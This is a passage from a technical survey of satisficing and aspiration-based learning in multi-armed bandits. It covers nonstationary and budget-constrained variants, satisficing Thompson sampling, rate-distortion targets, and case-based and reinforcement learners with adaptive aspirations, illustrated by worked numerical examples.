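Shinriki and colleagues also interpret the rule in Bayesian terms. The learner makes the same choices if it estimates each arm's mean as a weighted average of its average observed reward and S, where the weight on S is the share of pulls that went to other arms. The estimate for an abandoned arm then drifts toward S, although the learner discards no data. They call this "pseudo-forgetting" and illustrate it by simulating two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8, with S = 0.6. The learner alternated between the arms for 100 rounds and then followed the rule. By the formula, its estimate for the 0.2 arm is about 0.4 at round 100 and about 0.58 at round 1,000 if it has not returned to that arm. The drift is harmless here because the estimate for the 0.8 arm stays above 0.6. If no arm reaches S, the abandoned arm eventually has the highest estimate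 and the learner goes back to it.

The main experiment used eight arms, each with a probability of giving a reward of 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It included 1,000 simulations with the threshold S halfway between the best and second-best means, and 1,000 with S = 1.0. At the halfway threshold, the rule had lower standard regret than SAT-UCB+. At 1.0, its regret grew linearly, and a randomized version of the rule, Softsatisficing, performed almost identically.

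A variant that lowers S in response to the evidence had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ at both thresholds. It compares the arm with the best average so far, a, with every other arm. If another arm has an average of b after n pulls, the comparison gives the level

a + (a − b) × τ/(1 − τ), with τ = exp(−n × I(b, a)),

where I is Lai and Robbins's measure of how much one pull helps to tell two arms apart. The highest of these levels becomes the new S, unless it exceeds the original one. For example, 30 pulls of the 0.7 arm that average 0.7, against a best average of 0.8, give a level of 0.875. After 100 such pulls the level is 0.806. As the evidence against the other arms builds up, S approaches the best average and the learner explores less. This is one precise version of Simon's idea that aspirations fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, but Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that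 the adjusted rule keeps regret low in general.

They scored all the learners by standard regret for two reasons. They wanted to compare satisficers with Thompson sampling, which aims for the best arm. Also, when S is out of reach, satisficing regret grows linearly for every learner, so the learners differ only in slope. The formula for S = 0.9 supports the second reason, since both measures rank the learners in the same order. Standard regret is also reasonable at the halfway threshold, where only the best arm passes. It would be less suitable for a threshold like 0.6 in the running example, because it penalizes a satisficer for settling on the 0.7 arm.

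### Rewards that change

Now suppose that the arms' means can change. Zhang and colleagues divide the horizon into L stretches, each with constant means and at least one arm that exceeds S. If the start of each stretch is known, the learner can restart a constant-regret algorithm each time, which gives satisficing regret of order L. If the starts are unknown, the best possible regret is of order L log T when L is at least 2.

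The two-arm running bandit with S = 0.6 is close to the example in their proof. Suppose the arms swap mean rewards once, so that the 0.8 arm becomes the 0.4 arm and the 0.4 arm becomes the 0.8 arm. Simple-Sat adapts slowly because it averages over all past rewards. If it has played the good arm for 5,000 rounds before the swap, that arm's average takes about 5,000 more rounds to fall to 0.6. During those rounds the mean reward is 0.2 below the threshold, for a total shortfall of about 1,000.

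The learner could react faster by averaging only its last m rewards and leaving the arm when that average drops below 0.6. But the 0.8 arm's average can also drop below 0.6 by chance, with probability roughly e^(−cm) for some constant c, and this could happen in any of about T rounds. To keep the number of false alarms from growing with T, the learner needs an m of at least about (log T)/c. It then needs on the order of log T pulls to notice a real swap, and it earns too little on each of them. In an unchanging bandit the learner can avoid this trade-off because its old rewards remain valid and its average gets steadier over time.

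This rough argument covers only one way of detecting a change, but the proof by Zhang and colleagues covers every learner. Locating one change among the many rounds where it might have happened takes information of order log T. In their example, a pull provides information about the timing only in proportion to the probability that the learner is pulling the failing arm. Any learner therefore has to incur some satisficing regret to get the information.

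Their own algorithm, Nonstationary-Sat, achieves the L log T rate:

1. Pull the arms in turn until one arm's lower confidence bound reaches S.
2. Stay with that arm until its upper confidence bound falls below S. Then return to step 1.

The algorithm calculates these bounds over windows of the arm's last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rewards, and uses the window that gives the strongest evidence. Old rewards therefore cannot hide a recent change for long.

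Nonstationary-Sat has lower regret than Simple-Sat only over long horizons. If the two arms swap halfway through 10,000 rounds, the formulas give a regret of about 1,100 for Nonstationary-Sat, slightly more than Simple-Sat's 1,000. If they swap halfway through a million rounds, the formulas give about 2,300 for Nonstationary-Sat and 100,000 for Simple-Sat. Nonstationary-Sat's confidence margins allow for much noisier rewards than the 0s and 1s of this bandit, so narrower margins would reduce its regret.

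Simple-Sat's regret again has a constant bound, independent of both T and L, if one arm exceeds S throughout and no arm ever goes from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. For example, the 0.8 arm could stay as it is while the 0.4 arm improves to 0.7 at an unknown time. Before the improvement, the 0.4 arm has never been satisfactory, so no earlier run of high rewards keeps its average up. Afterwards it is satisfactory, so pulling it adds no regret. Zhang and colleagues show that these conditions are sufficient but leave open whether weaker ones would be.

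Even without them, satisficing can have much lower regret than maximizing. Existing algorithms for changing bandits have regret of order √(LT), ignoring logarithmic factors, when measured against the best arm in each round. Over a long horizon with few changes, this is far larger than the L log T rate for satisficing, although that rate assumes that the arms' distances from S do not shrink as T grows.

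### Budgets that run out

In a bandit with knapsacks, each pull produces a reward and uses some of a limited resource. Once a resource runs out, the learner must play a null arm for all remaining rounds, which gives no reward and uses no resources. A retailer with a fixed purchasing budget faces this kind of problem, since large early orders leave less money for later ones. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) study when a learner can keep its rewards above the threshold S without running out of resources.

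In the earlier problems, any learner with low standard regret also had low satisficing regret if S was within reach. This no longer holds with a budget. Suppose an arm always pays 1 and uses one unit, the budget is T/2 units, and S = 1/4. A learner that alternates between this arm and the null arm, which pays 0, earns T/2, the most the budget allows, so its standard regret is zero. But its satisficing regret is T/8, because it falls short of S by 1/4 in half the rounds and rewards above S in the other rounds do not offset this.

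A learner can avoid this regret by tossing a fair coin every round to choose between the two arms. Its mean reward is 1/2 in each round, and Feng and colleagues compare this mean with S, rather than the mean of the arm that comes up. They measure regret this way because often no single arm both meets the threshold and fits the budget. Suppose an arm with mean reward 0.8 uses 1 unit per pull and an arm with mean reward 0.4 uses 0.2, with a budget of 0.6 units per round and S = 0.5. Pulling the first arm every round would exceed the budget, and the second arm's mean reward is below S. Choosing each arm with equal probability gives a mean reward of 0.6 and uses 0.6 units per round on average, so it meets both requirements. However, the measure assigns regret to the alternating learner and not to the coin-tossing one, even though both earn the same reward on average. This difference may not matter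 to an operator whose target applies to a weekly average.

Even a learner that knows the best mixture from the start can run out of budget early, because the coin may pick the higher-consumption arm more often than expected. In this example, consumption over 10,000 rounds has a mean of 6,000 units, which is exactly the budget, and a standard deviation of 40. The learner spends about 27 rounds on average with no budget left, and each of those rounds adds 0.5 to its satisficing regret, for a total of about 13. Over a million rounds the total is about 130, so this regret grows with √T.

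SELECTwK, the algorithm by Feng and colleagues, adapts SELECT to these difficulties:

1. Set aside part of each resource, an amount slightly above order √T, to absorb random overspending. Plan with the rest.
2. In each stage, run an ordinary algorithm for bandits with knapsacks, with a proportionate share of the planned budget. Average the mixtures it used into one candidate mixture, and add some weight on the null arm.
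3. Use the candidate for a set number of rounds to collect data on its reward and its consumption.
4. Continue with it for as long as the lower confidence bound on its reward is at least S and the upper confidence bound on its use of each resource stays within the planned budget per round. If either test fails, start a longer stage.

Step 2 takes an average because the ordinary algorithm may switch between mixtures with high rewards and high consumption and mixtures with low rewards and low consumption. A random pick from its record, as in SELECT, could then fail one of the tests every time. The extra weight on the null arm lowers consumption to leave room for the margin of error in the second test. This weight shrinks as the stages get longer.

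If some mixture of arms within the budget has a mean reward above S, SELECTwK's satisficing regret is bounded by a constant. For K arms and d resources, this constant is of order dK/(exceeding gap), ignoring logarithmic factors, where the exceeding gap is the distance from S up to the best mean reward achievable within the budget. The bound requires an ordinary algorithm that keeps its shortfalls small round by round. An algorithm that is only known to have low standard regret might behave like the alternating learner, and the exceeding gap is then squared in the bound. If no mixture within the budget reaches S, SELECTwK keeps the ordinary algorithm's bound on standard regret, again up to logarithmic factors, as in the problem without a budget.

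The reserve in step 1 can take up much of the budget over short horizons. In the example with 6,000 units and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm sets aside about 4,400 units, which leaves too little for any mixture to reach S. Over a million rounds, it sets aside about 53,000 of 600,000 units.

Feng and colleagues simulated a seller who offers an item to T buyers in turn at a whole-number price from 1 to 10. A buyer accepts price p with probability 1 − 0.1p. If the stock is large enough, the best price is 5, which earns 2.5 per buyer. They tested a stock of 0.6 items per buyer, which is more than this price needs, and a stock of 0.4, for which the best price is 6, earning 2.4 per buyer. T ranged from 500 to 6,000, with 1,000 repetitions. They compared SELECTwK with TS-fixed, a version of Thompson sampling for limited stock, and also used TS-fixed as the ordinary algorithm inside SELECTwK.

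With S = 1, SELECTwK's satisficing regret stopped growing once the horizon passed about 500 buyers with the larger stock and 1,000 with the smaller one, while TS-fixed's kept growing. With S = 5, which no price can reach, SELECTwK had lower standard regret than TS-fixed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to SELECTwK's long runs with near-optimal candidates, during which TS-fixed continues to explore.

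These tests leave out much of what makes budgets difficult. Prices 6, 7 and 8 each earn more than 1 per buyer, and even the smaller stock is enough for any of them, so the seller never needs to mix prices. The simulated version must also have held back less stock than the theory prescribes, because the formula gives a reserve of about 810 items for 500 buyers, but the larger stock is only 300. The experiments therefore support the general approach, but not the safety margins for which Feng and colleagues proved constant regret.

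## Targets set by the cost of learning

In the last two sections, the threshold came from outside the learner, for instance from a revenue target. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy) starts from a learner that has no such threshold and aims to maximize reward. It has so many arms or so little time that searching for the best arm may lose more reward than finding it would gain. How good an arm has to be then depends on how much reward the learner would lose by searching further.

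Their first example is a bandit with a very large number of arms, K. Each arm pays the same amount every time, and the learner believes that any amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A single pull reveals an arm's payoff, but after t pulls the probability of having found the best arm is at most t/K. With a million arms and 10,000 rounds, that probability is at most 1%.

Suppose the learner instead tries one arm after another and stays with the first that pays at least 1 − ε. This takes about 1/ε pulls, however many arms there are. The rejected arms fall short of the best by about 1/2 on average, so the search costs about 1/(2ε). The arm it keeps falls short by ε/2 on average, so for small ε and large T

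standard regret ≈ 1/(2ε) + εT/2.

The sum is smallest at ε = 1/√T, where it equals √T. Over 100 rounds, the learner should accept any arm that yields at least 0.9, for a regret of about 10. Over 10,000 rounds it should require 0.99, and over a million, 0.999. The tolerance ε shrinks as the horizon grows because the learner then benefits from a better arm for more rounds.

Russo and Van Roy express patience through a discount factor α, which makes a reward one round later worth α times as much. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − α) rounds. With a suitable ε, discounted regret in this example is at most 1/√(1 − α), which is 100 for α = 0.9999.

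Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, does far worse. With so many untried arms, one is almost certainly better than any tried so far, so the learner tries a new arm in every round. Its discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − α)), or 5,000 for the same α.

### Satisficing Thompson sampling

If rewards are random, the learner can't tell from one pull whether an arm is good enough. Satisficing Thompson sampling handles this by changing what the learner looks for. Its target is the first arm with a mean within ε of the best, and each round goes as follows:

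1. For every arm tried so far, draw a mean at random from the current beliefs about that arm.
2. Go through these arms in the order in which they were first tried, and play the first one whose drawn mean is within ε of the best possible mean. If there is none, play a new arm.
3. Update the beliefs about the chosen arm with the reward it gave.

The learner thus plays each arm with the probability that it is the target. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, all means between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, and ε = 0.05. The learner looks for a mean of at least 0.95. An arm that paid 1 on its only pull has a 10% chance of meeting this threshold, and an arm that paid 1 ten times in a row has a 43% chance. Good results therefore make the learner more likely to return to an arm. With ε = 0, the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling.

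Russo and Van Roy simulated both rules on 250 arms over 500 rounds, with ε = 0.05 and 5,000 repetitions. Regret per round fell much faster early on with the satisficing rule, whether or not rewards were random.

They also simulated a website that chooses among 400 advertisements. An advertisement's revenue depends partly on features it shares with others, such as bright colors, and partly on an effect of its own. Over the first 50 rounds, satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per round, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A satisficing version that ignored the shared features earned 0.79, so much of the gain came from combining satisficing with using results from one advertisement to learn about others.

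Russo and Van Roy use "satisficing regret" in a different sense. They measure it from a level ε below the best mean and give credit for rewards above that level. Without discounting, it equals standard regret minus εT, so it ranks learners exactly as standard regret does. They treat satisficing as a way to maximize reward when learning is costly, whereas a learner with a fixed S of 0.6 gains nothing by moving from the 0.7 arm to the 0.8 arm.

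In the running bandit example, a tolerance of ε = 0.2 would also set the acceptable level at 0.6, but it would be a poor choice over 10,000 rounds. By Lai and Robbins's formula, learning to tell the 0.7 arm from the 0.8 arm results in a regret of about 33, while settling on the 0.7 arm results in a regret of 1,000. A wide tolerance makes sense when there are many more arms or far fewer rounds.

### A regret bound that does not depend on the number of arms

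Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, give a bound for T rounds without discounting. Let p be the probability that a random arm is within ε of the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the arms are independent draws from the same distribution, satisficing Thompson sampling has

standard regret ≤ √(T × price × information) + εT,

with information = 1 + ln(1/p) and price = 2 × (2 + (1 + ln T)/p).

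The term εT covers the reward lost because the target is worse than the best arm, and the square root covers the reward lost while the learner is finding the target.

"Information" is an upper limit on how much the learner has to find out to identify the target, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With p = 0.1, the first good-enough arm is the tenth on average, and identifying it takes about 4.7 bits. Identifying the best of 250 equally promising arms takes 8 bits, and the best of a million takes 20.

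The "price" is an upper limit on the squared shortfall from the target in a round, divided by the information gained in that round. It contains 1/p because the learner has to search through more arms when good ones are rare. The shortfall in each round is therefore at most √(price × information gained). Over all rounds, the information gained cannot exceed the information needed to identify the target. The sum of the square roots is largest when the gains are spread evenly over the T rounds, so the total shortfall is at most √(T × price × information needed).

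For ε = 0.05, p = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the information term is 3.3 and the information ratio is 208. The square root is about 2,620, and εT adds 500, giving a bound of about 3,120 for any number of arms. The bound for ordinary Thompson sampling is √(½ × K × T × ln K), which exceeds 3,120 when there are more than about 335 arms and reaches about 5,900 for 1,000 arms.

These guarantees are loose. If all means between 0 and 1 are equally likely and there are very many arms, p equals ε, and the bound for ε = 0.05 rises to about 4,560. Picking arms at random would give a regret of 5,000. Russo and Van Roy simulated this case with ε = 3/√T for horizons from about 150 to 36,000 rounds, and regret appeared to grow only with √T, though they have no proof of this. They do prove that, for the least favorable distributions of arms, no learner can improve much on their discounted version of the bound.

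With a fixed ε, the balance between the two terms changes as the horizon grows. At T = 1,000,000 and p = 0.1, the square root is about 31,500, while εT is 50,000. Most of the bound then comes from the target's shortfall, so a smaller ε would be worth the extra search unless good arms become far rarer as ε shrinks.

Whether tolerance makes learning easier also depends on what is assumed about the arms. In an example from Lu and colleagues, one arm gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. With any tolerance below 1, that arm is still the only target, and the learner can do no better than try every arm.

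### Targets that the learner computes

"The first arm within ε" is one possible target, but another might balance information and reward better. Russo and Van Roy connect the choice of target to rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how far a message can be compressed if some error is acceptable. Here the message is the learner's knowledge about the arms, and the error is the reward it loses by choosing an arm from incomplete knowledge. For any acceptable average loss, the learner needs some minimum amount of information.

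Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the learner compute its own target in every round. It looks for the target with the smallest value of

information needed + β × (expected squared shortfall from the best arm).

The designer chooses β, the weight on lost reward. With β near 0, any target that requires learning is too expensive, so the learner picks arms at random. As β grows without limit, the target becomes the best arm and the rule becomes ordinary Thompson sampling. To find the target in between, the learner does the following in each round:

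1. Draw a number of plausible bandits from the current beliefs. In each one, start with equal target probabilities for all arms.
2. Average each arm's probability over the drawn bandits. Then, within each bandit, make the arm's new probability proportional to this average times exp(−β × squared shortfall). Repeat this step until the probabilities stop changing much.
3. Pick one of the drawn bandits at random and choose an arm according to its probabilities.

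The average in step 2 favors arms that do reasonably well in many plausible bandits, since the learner needs little information to choose them.

Arumugam and Van Roy's regret bound uses β = T/Γ, where Γ is again an upper limit on the price of information. For K unrelated arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Γ can be K/2, so β equals T when there are two arms. Suppose a learner knows the means of two arms but not which arm has which. At the start, its computed target is the better arm with these probabilities:

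| Horizon T | Means 0.8 and 0.7 | Means 0.8 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 83% |
| 100 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Over 10 rounds, the target is almost as likely to be the 0.7 arm as the 0.8 arm, but it is usually not the 0.4 arm. Over 1,000 rounds, it is almost always the best arm. The learner becomes more demanding as its horizon grows, without anyone having to set ε.

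In simulations with independent arms, Arumugam and Van Roy found values of β that led the learner to the best arm faster than Thompson sampling did. With smaller values, it settled for lower reward. They ran each setting only 10 times and found the useful values of β by trying many.

*The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) compares computed targets with "the first arm within ε" on bandits with 50 arms. It reports that the computed targets lost less reward for the same amount of information. The comparison covers only the targets at the first round, and a target that needs less information is not always easier to learn.

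The target in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows why. It is a random choice among all arms within ε of the best. With very many arms and p = 0.1, this target takes only about 3.3 bits, compared with 4.7 for the first such arm. But a random good arm is almost certainly one the learner has not tried, so a learner that matched its choices to this target would keep trying new arms, as ordinary Thompson sampling does. Russo and Van Roy warn that the information ratio depends on the target and may be infinite for a bad one. The K/2 bound for computed targets has a related weakness, because it grows with the number of arms.

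*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2025) uses rate-distortion theory to bound the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling when the arms form a continuous range. The analysis uses simplified targets, but the learner still aims for the best arm.

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) replaces the single target with a sequence of increasingly complex ones. Each target covers a finite part of the environment, so a learner that kept the same one would eventually run out of useful things to learn. A learner that keeps moving to richer targets can continue to gain information that raises its reward.

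### Targets for changing rewards

When the arms' means change quickly, even a patient learner may fail to track the best arm. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) therefore replaces the target arm with a satisficing action sequence, a series of choices nearly as good as always taking the best arm but requiring less information to follow.

One such sequence stays with an arm until its mean falls more than D below the current best, then switches to the best arm. With D = 0.2, a sequence on the 0.8 arm stays there if that arm swaps means with the 0.7 arm, but switches if it swaps with the 0.4 arm. The learner cannot see the true means, so in each round it draws a plausible history of all the means from its beliefs, applies the switching rule to that history and plays the arm the rule selects for the current round.

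Another target is the best sequence of arms with at most m − 1 switches. For three arms with rewards of 0 or 1, T = 10,000 rounds and m = 10, Min and Russo's formulas limit the learner's average shortfall from this sequence to about 0.12 per round. This limit holds however erratically the arms' mean rewards change, but if they change often, the sequence itself may fall far short of choosing the best arm in every round.

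Satisficing has the clearest advantage over Thompson sampling when each arm's mean has a fixed part and a part that fluctuates almost independently from round to round. Thompson sampling keeps exploring to learn about fluctuations that will be gone by the next round. A satisficing version that targets the arm with the highest fixed part ignores these fluctuations and can settle on one arm.

### Beliefs about the best

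One objection to all these targets is that the learner must measure a shortfall from a best arm it does not know. In the version for very many arms, it measures from the highest mean its beliefs allow. If it believes means go up to 1 when they stop at 0.8, then with ε = 0.05 it searches for an arm that doesn't exist. In the example without random rewards, it would try a new arm in every round and earn 0.4 on average, when it could have earned nearly 0.8.

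With a limited number of arms, the learner can instead draw a mean for every arm, including those it has not tried, and measure ε from the highest draw. Evidence can then correct a mistaken belief about the best arm, but this takes more learning. In the running bandit with ε = 0.2, a learner on the 0.7 arm must check that neither of the other arms has a mean above 0.9. With a fixed S of 0.6, it would only have to check the 0.7 arm. However, S may be higher than every arm's mean, whereas at least one of a limited number of arms always meets a target defined by ε, because the best arm qualifies.

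Min and Russo suggest that beliefs can come from experience with similar problems. A company that has run thousands of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, can use them to estimate how much the versions in a new test are likely to differ. This works only if the new test resembles the old ones. Without such experience, the learner is like Simon's house seller, who knew too little about later offers to calculate his best acceptance price.

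## Aspirations that follow a single decision maker's own payoffs

A learner without useful beliefs about the best arm can base its aspiration on its own payoffs. Simon conjectured that adapting aspirations might lead to optimal choice in the long run. The running example, a two-arm bandit with a 0.8 arm and a 0.4 arm, is a simple test of this conjecture. The learner passes if it ends up playing the 0.8 arm almost every time. Whether it does depends on what else it remembers and how it reacts to a disappointing payoff.

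### Scores that add up

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, apply their case-based decision theory to bandits. The theory is meant for situations so unfamiliar that people cannot list what might happen, let alone attach probabilities to it. A case-based decision maker instead remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, an action and a result, and judges an action by its results in similar problems. In a bandit every round poses the same problem, so all rounds count equally. The score of an arm is

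score = Σ (payoff − H),

where H is the current aspiration level and the sum runs over all past uses of the arm. The learner plays the arm with the highest score. An untried arm has a score of 0, as if it would pay exactly H. When H changes, the learner judges all its past payoffs again by the new level.

With a fixed H, this is the same choice rule as the one Shinriki and colleagues study, so an aspiration above both arms again keeps their accumulated shortfalls roughly equal. With H = 1, the 0.8 arm falls short by 0.2 per pull on average and the 0.4 arm by 0.6. After n₁ pulls of the 0.8 arm and n₂ pulls of the 0.4 arm,

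0.2 × n₁ ≈ 0.6 × n₂.

The learner therefore plays the 0.8 arm three times as often as the 0.4 arm and earns 0.7 per round on average, as does Robbins's learner, which switches coins after every tail.

For any fixed aspiration H above 0.8, the same balance gives the 0.8 arm a share of (H − 0.4)/(2H − 1.2) of all rounds. This is 51% at H = 10, 83% at H = 0.9 and 98% at H = 0.81. When the aspiration is very high, both arms fall short of it by almost the same proportion, so the learner plays them almost equally often. As the aspiration falls toward 0.8, the better arm's shortfall approaches zero while the worse arm's approaches 0.4, so the learner plays the better arm in nearly every round.

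An aspiration that is too low can instead keep the learner from ever trying the better arm. With H = 0.3, both arms exceed the aspiration on average. If the learner starts with the 0.4 arm, that arm's score rises by an average of 0.1 per pull, while the untried 0.8 arm's score stays at 0. The 0.4 arm's score has about a 22% chance of never dropping below 0, in which case the learner never tries the 0.8 arm.

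Any fixed aspiration between 0.4 and 0.8 would lead the learner to the better arm, since only that arm's score would rise. But choosing such a level requires knowing roughly what the arms' payoffs are. Gilboa and Schmeidler look for a way to adjust H that works without this knowledge.

### Realistic and ambitious aspirations

They call an aspiration realistic if it moves toward the best average payoff the learner has seen so far. In each round,

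new H = α × old H + (1 − α) × (best average so far),

with α between 0 and 1. A value of α close to 1 means slow adjustment.

An aspiration can be ambitious because it starts high or because the learner raises it from time to time. To raise it, the learner sets H to the best average plus a fixed amount h in certain rounds. There are infinitely many such rounds, but their share of all rounds tends to zero. For example, they could be rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which make up 1% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1% of the first million.

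Gilboa and Schmeidler prove a theorem for each kind of ambition. Both theorems hold for any finite number of arms whose payoffs are independent from round to round and have a finite variance. If the aspiration is realistic and starts high enough, the share of rounds spent on the best arm tends to 1 with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The required starting level depends on the arms and on the desired probability, so no single level works for every bandit. If the aspiration is realistic and the learner keeps raising it, the share tends to 1 with probability 1, whatever the arms and the starting level. They conclude that continuing to raise the aspiration is more important than starting with a high one.

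The argument is simplest if the arms pay exactly 0.8 and 0.4 every time. A learner with a high initial aspiration finds both arms unsatisfactory and keeps switching. It soon learns what each one pays, and its aspiration falls toward 0.8. The 0.8 arm is then almost satisfactory, while the 0.4 arm still falls short by about 0.4, so the learner plays the 0.8 arm nearly all the time.

Without realism, the aspiration would stay high and the learner would keep dividing its time almost equally across the arms. A learner without ambition could start with an aspiration of 0.3, pick the 0.4 arm first and find it satisfactory. Its aspiration would then rise toward 0.4 but never pass it, so the learner would stay with that arm forever.

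Random payoffs make this second failure less certain. A run of zeros can push the 0.4 arm's score below the other arm's, and the learner then tries the other arm. How far the score can fall depends on α, because the aspiration also falls during the run. Suppose the learner has played the 0.4 arm for a long time and the 0.8 arm only once, when it paid 0. The 0.8 arm's score is then about −0.4. With α = 0.9, a long run of zeros can push the 0.4 arm's score down to about −3.6, so the learner will probably return to the 0.8 arm. With α = 0.4, the score cannot fall below about −0.27, so the learner never returns. Realism alone may therefore be enough in a noisy bandit if the aspiration moves slowly, but this is not guaranteed.

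Raising the aspiration can free the learner from this trap. Suppose it has played the 0.4 arm 1,000 times when it raises H to 0.6. The 0.4 arm's score drops to about −200 because the extra 0.2 is subtracted from every past payoff. The 0.8 arm's score drops only to −0.6, so the learner switches to it. With α = 0.9, the 0.4 arm's score would still be about −24 after 20 rounds even if the aspiration were falling back to 0.4. By then the learner has pulled the 0.8 arm about 20 more times and that arm almost certainly has the better average, so the aspiration moves toward 0.8 instead. A learner that has spent more rounds on the wrong arm tests the other one more thoroughly after a raise.

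### The cost of a high start and of later raises

A high starting aspiration is impractical if the aspiration adjusts quickly. Its distance from the best average shrinks by the factor α in every round, so the starting level has to grow exponentially with the number of rounds the learner needs for its trials. If each arm needs 25 pulls and neither arm's payoff ever exceeds 1, the formula in Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof gives a sufficient starting level of about 80,000 for α = 0.9 and about 7 for α = 0.99. A lower start may well work in practice, but these figures show why Gilboa and Schmeidler prefer to raise the aspiration later.

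Those raises also reduce payoffs, because each one eventually sends the learner back to the worse arm for a while. In the running bandit with h = 0.2, a raise from the correct aspiration of 0.8 takes H to 1, where the learner aims for three pulls of the 0.8 arm to each pull of the 0.4 arm. If the 0.8 arm has been pulled more than three times as often as the 0.4 arm, the learner switches to the 0.4 arm until the aspiration has fallen far enough.

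If the arms yield exactly 0.8 and 0.4, with α = 0.9 and raises in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the learner plays the 0.4 arm in roughly 10% of the first 10,000 rounds and roughly 2% of the first million. Its standard regret is then about 400 at 10,000 rounds and 9,000 at a million, compared with about 10 and 14 for Lai and Robbins's bound. The share of the best arm tends to 1, as the theorem requires, but regret grows much faster than log T. Rarer raises would reduce the regret, but a learner on the wrong arm would then wait longer for its next chance to switch. Robbins's forced samples involve the same trade-off, and neither he nor Gilboa and Schmeidler say how frequent the interruptions should be.

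They compare the raises to the random disturbances in simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape one that is only locally best. A realistic aspiration alone leads the learner to the best of the arms it has tried often enough, and the raises ensure that it tries every arm.

### Why the learner adds instead of averaging

The learner uses averages to set its aspiration but sums to choose an arm. Gilboa and Schmeidler acknowledge that this looks inconsistent, and explain it with the example of a person who chooses a restaurant every day. When a guest with one evening in town asks for the best restaurant, the person names the one with the highest average. The person may eat elsewhere that night, having been to the best restaurant the day before. The average measures how good an option is, while the sum also reflects a growing wish for change.

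The result depends on using sums. If the learner compared averages, H would be subtracted equally from both arms and would not affect the choice. The learner could then get stuck after a bad start, like the one in the first section that always pulls the arm with the higher average so far. With sums, a disappointing arm becomes less attractive each time the learner uses it. At an aspiration of 1, a 0.8 arm that paid 0 on its first pull has a score of −1, and the learner returns to it after the 0.4 arm's second zero, which lowers that arm's score to −2.

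Using sums for both purposes would not work either, since the aspiration might then never converge.

The theorem about high initial aspirations depends on the learner reassessing old payoffs as its aspiration changes. If it kept its original judgments, a very high initial aspiration could leave the best arm with such a low score that the learner never played it again, even after its aspiration had become realistic. The theorem about repeated raises holds whether or not the learner reassesses old payoffs.

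Neither theorem covers an infinite number of arms. Every untried arm has a score of 0, so a learner with a high aspiration would try new arms forever, as ordinary Thompson sampling does with a million arms. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest letting experience with one arm count toward similar ones. For example, a seller who has charged $20 has some idea of what would happen at $20.01. Gilboa and Schmeidler expect optimal choice to be possible with infinitely many arms too, but give no proof.

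### A learner that keeps only probabilities

Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, study a learner that stores only a probability of choosing each arm and an aspiration level, with no record of past payoffs. The learner becomes more likely to choose an arm again if its payoff is above the aspiration, and less likely if it is below. The aspiration then moves toward the payoff just received.

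In a simple version, the size of each step is proportional to the distance between payoff and aspiration. If the learner plays an arm that it had chosen with probability q and receives payoff x, it updates q and H as follows:

- If x ≥ H, new q = q + θ × (x − H) × (1 − q).
- If x < H, new q = q − θ × (H − x) × q.
- In either case, new H = H + λ × (x − H).

The other arm gets the remaining probability. The step sizes θ and λ are small positive numbers.

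If both are very small, luck evens out over the many rounds it takes for the probabilities to change noticeably, and the learner follows the average change closely. Let p be the probability of choosing the 0.8 arm. Apart from the step sizes, the average changes per round are

change in p = 0.4 × (1 − H) × p(1 − p) + H × [0.6 × (1 − p)² − 0.2 × p²],

change in H = 0.4 + 0.4p − H.

The first term in the change of p comes from payoffs of 1 and favors the 0.8 arm, which produces more of them. The second term comes from payoffs of 0, which push the learner away from whichever arm it has just played.

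The process is in equilibrium when both changes are zero. The aspiration then equals the average payoff, 0.4 + 0.4p, and substituting this into the first equation gives 3 − 9p² + 4p³ = 0. The solution is p = 0.69, so the learner keeps choosing the worse arm in about 31% of rounds, however long it plays. Its aspiration and average payoff are both 0.68, slightly less than Robbins's learner earns per round.

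The learner cannot settle on the better arm because that arm sometimes gives 0. If p were 1, a payoff of 1 could not raise it, but a payoff of 0, which comes in one round out of five, would lower it. At p = 0.69, the learner plays the 0.4 arm often enough that the zeros from that arm, together with the payoffs of 1, offset the zeros from the 0.8 arm.

The long-run shares of the 0.8 arm for both learners are as follows:

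| Aspiration | Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner | Börgers and Sarin's learner, simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | can lock in on either arm | 84% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 100% | 72% |
| Fixed at 1 | 75% | 63% |
| Fixed at 2 | 57% | 54% |
| Adaptive | 100% (realistic and ambitious) | 69% |

The second learner does better with an adaptive aspiration than with one fixed at 1 or 2. Börgers and Sarin explain that a learner whose aspiration adjusts may avoid being dissatisfied with even the best available option. With H = 2, every payoff falls short of the aspiration, which drives the learner away from both arms, and only slightly faster from the worse one.

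Adapting the aspiration helps much more when payoffs are not random. Suppose the arms always yield 0.8 and 0.4. With a fixed aspiration of 1, the learner's share on the better arm is still 63%, since both payoffs fall short as before. But an adaptive aspiration settles between the two payoffs, so the 0.8 arm always counts as a success and the 0.4 arm as a failure, and the share rises to 100%. In the running bandit, adaptation adds only six percentage points because the better arm sometimes yields zero, which counts as a failure at any aspiration between 0 and 1.

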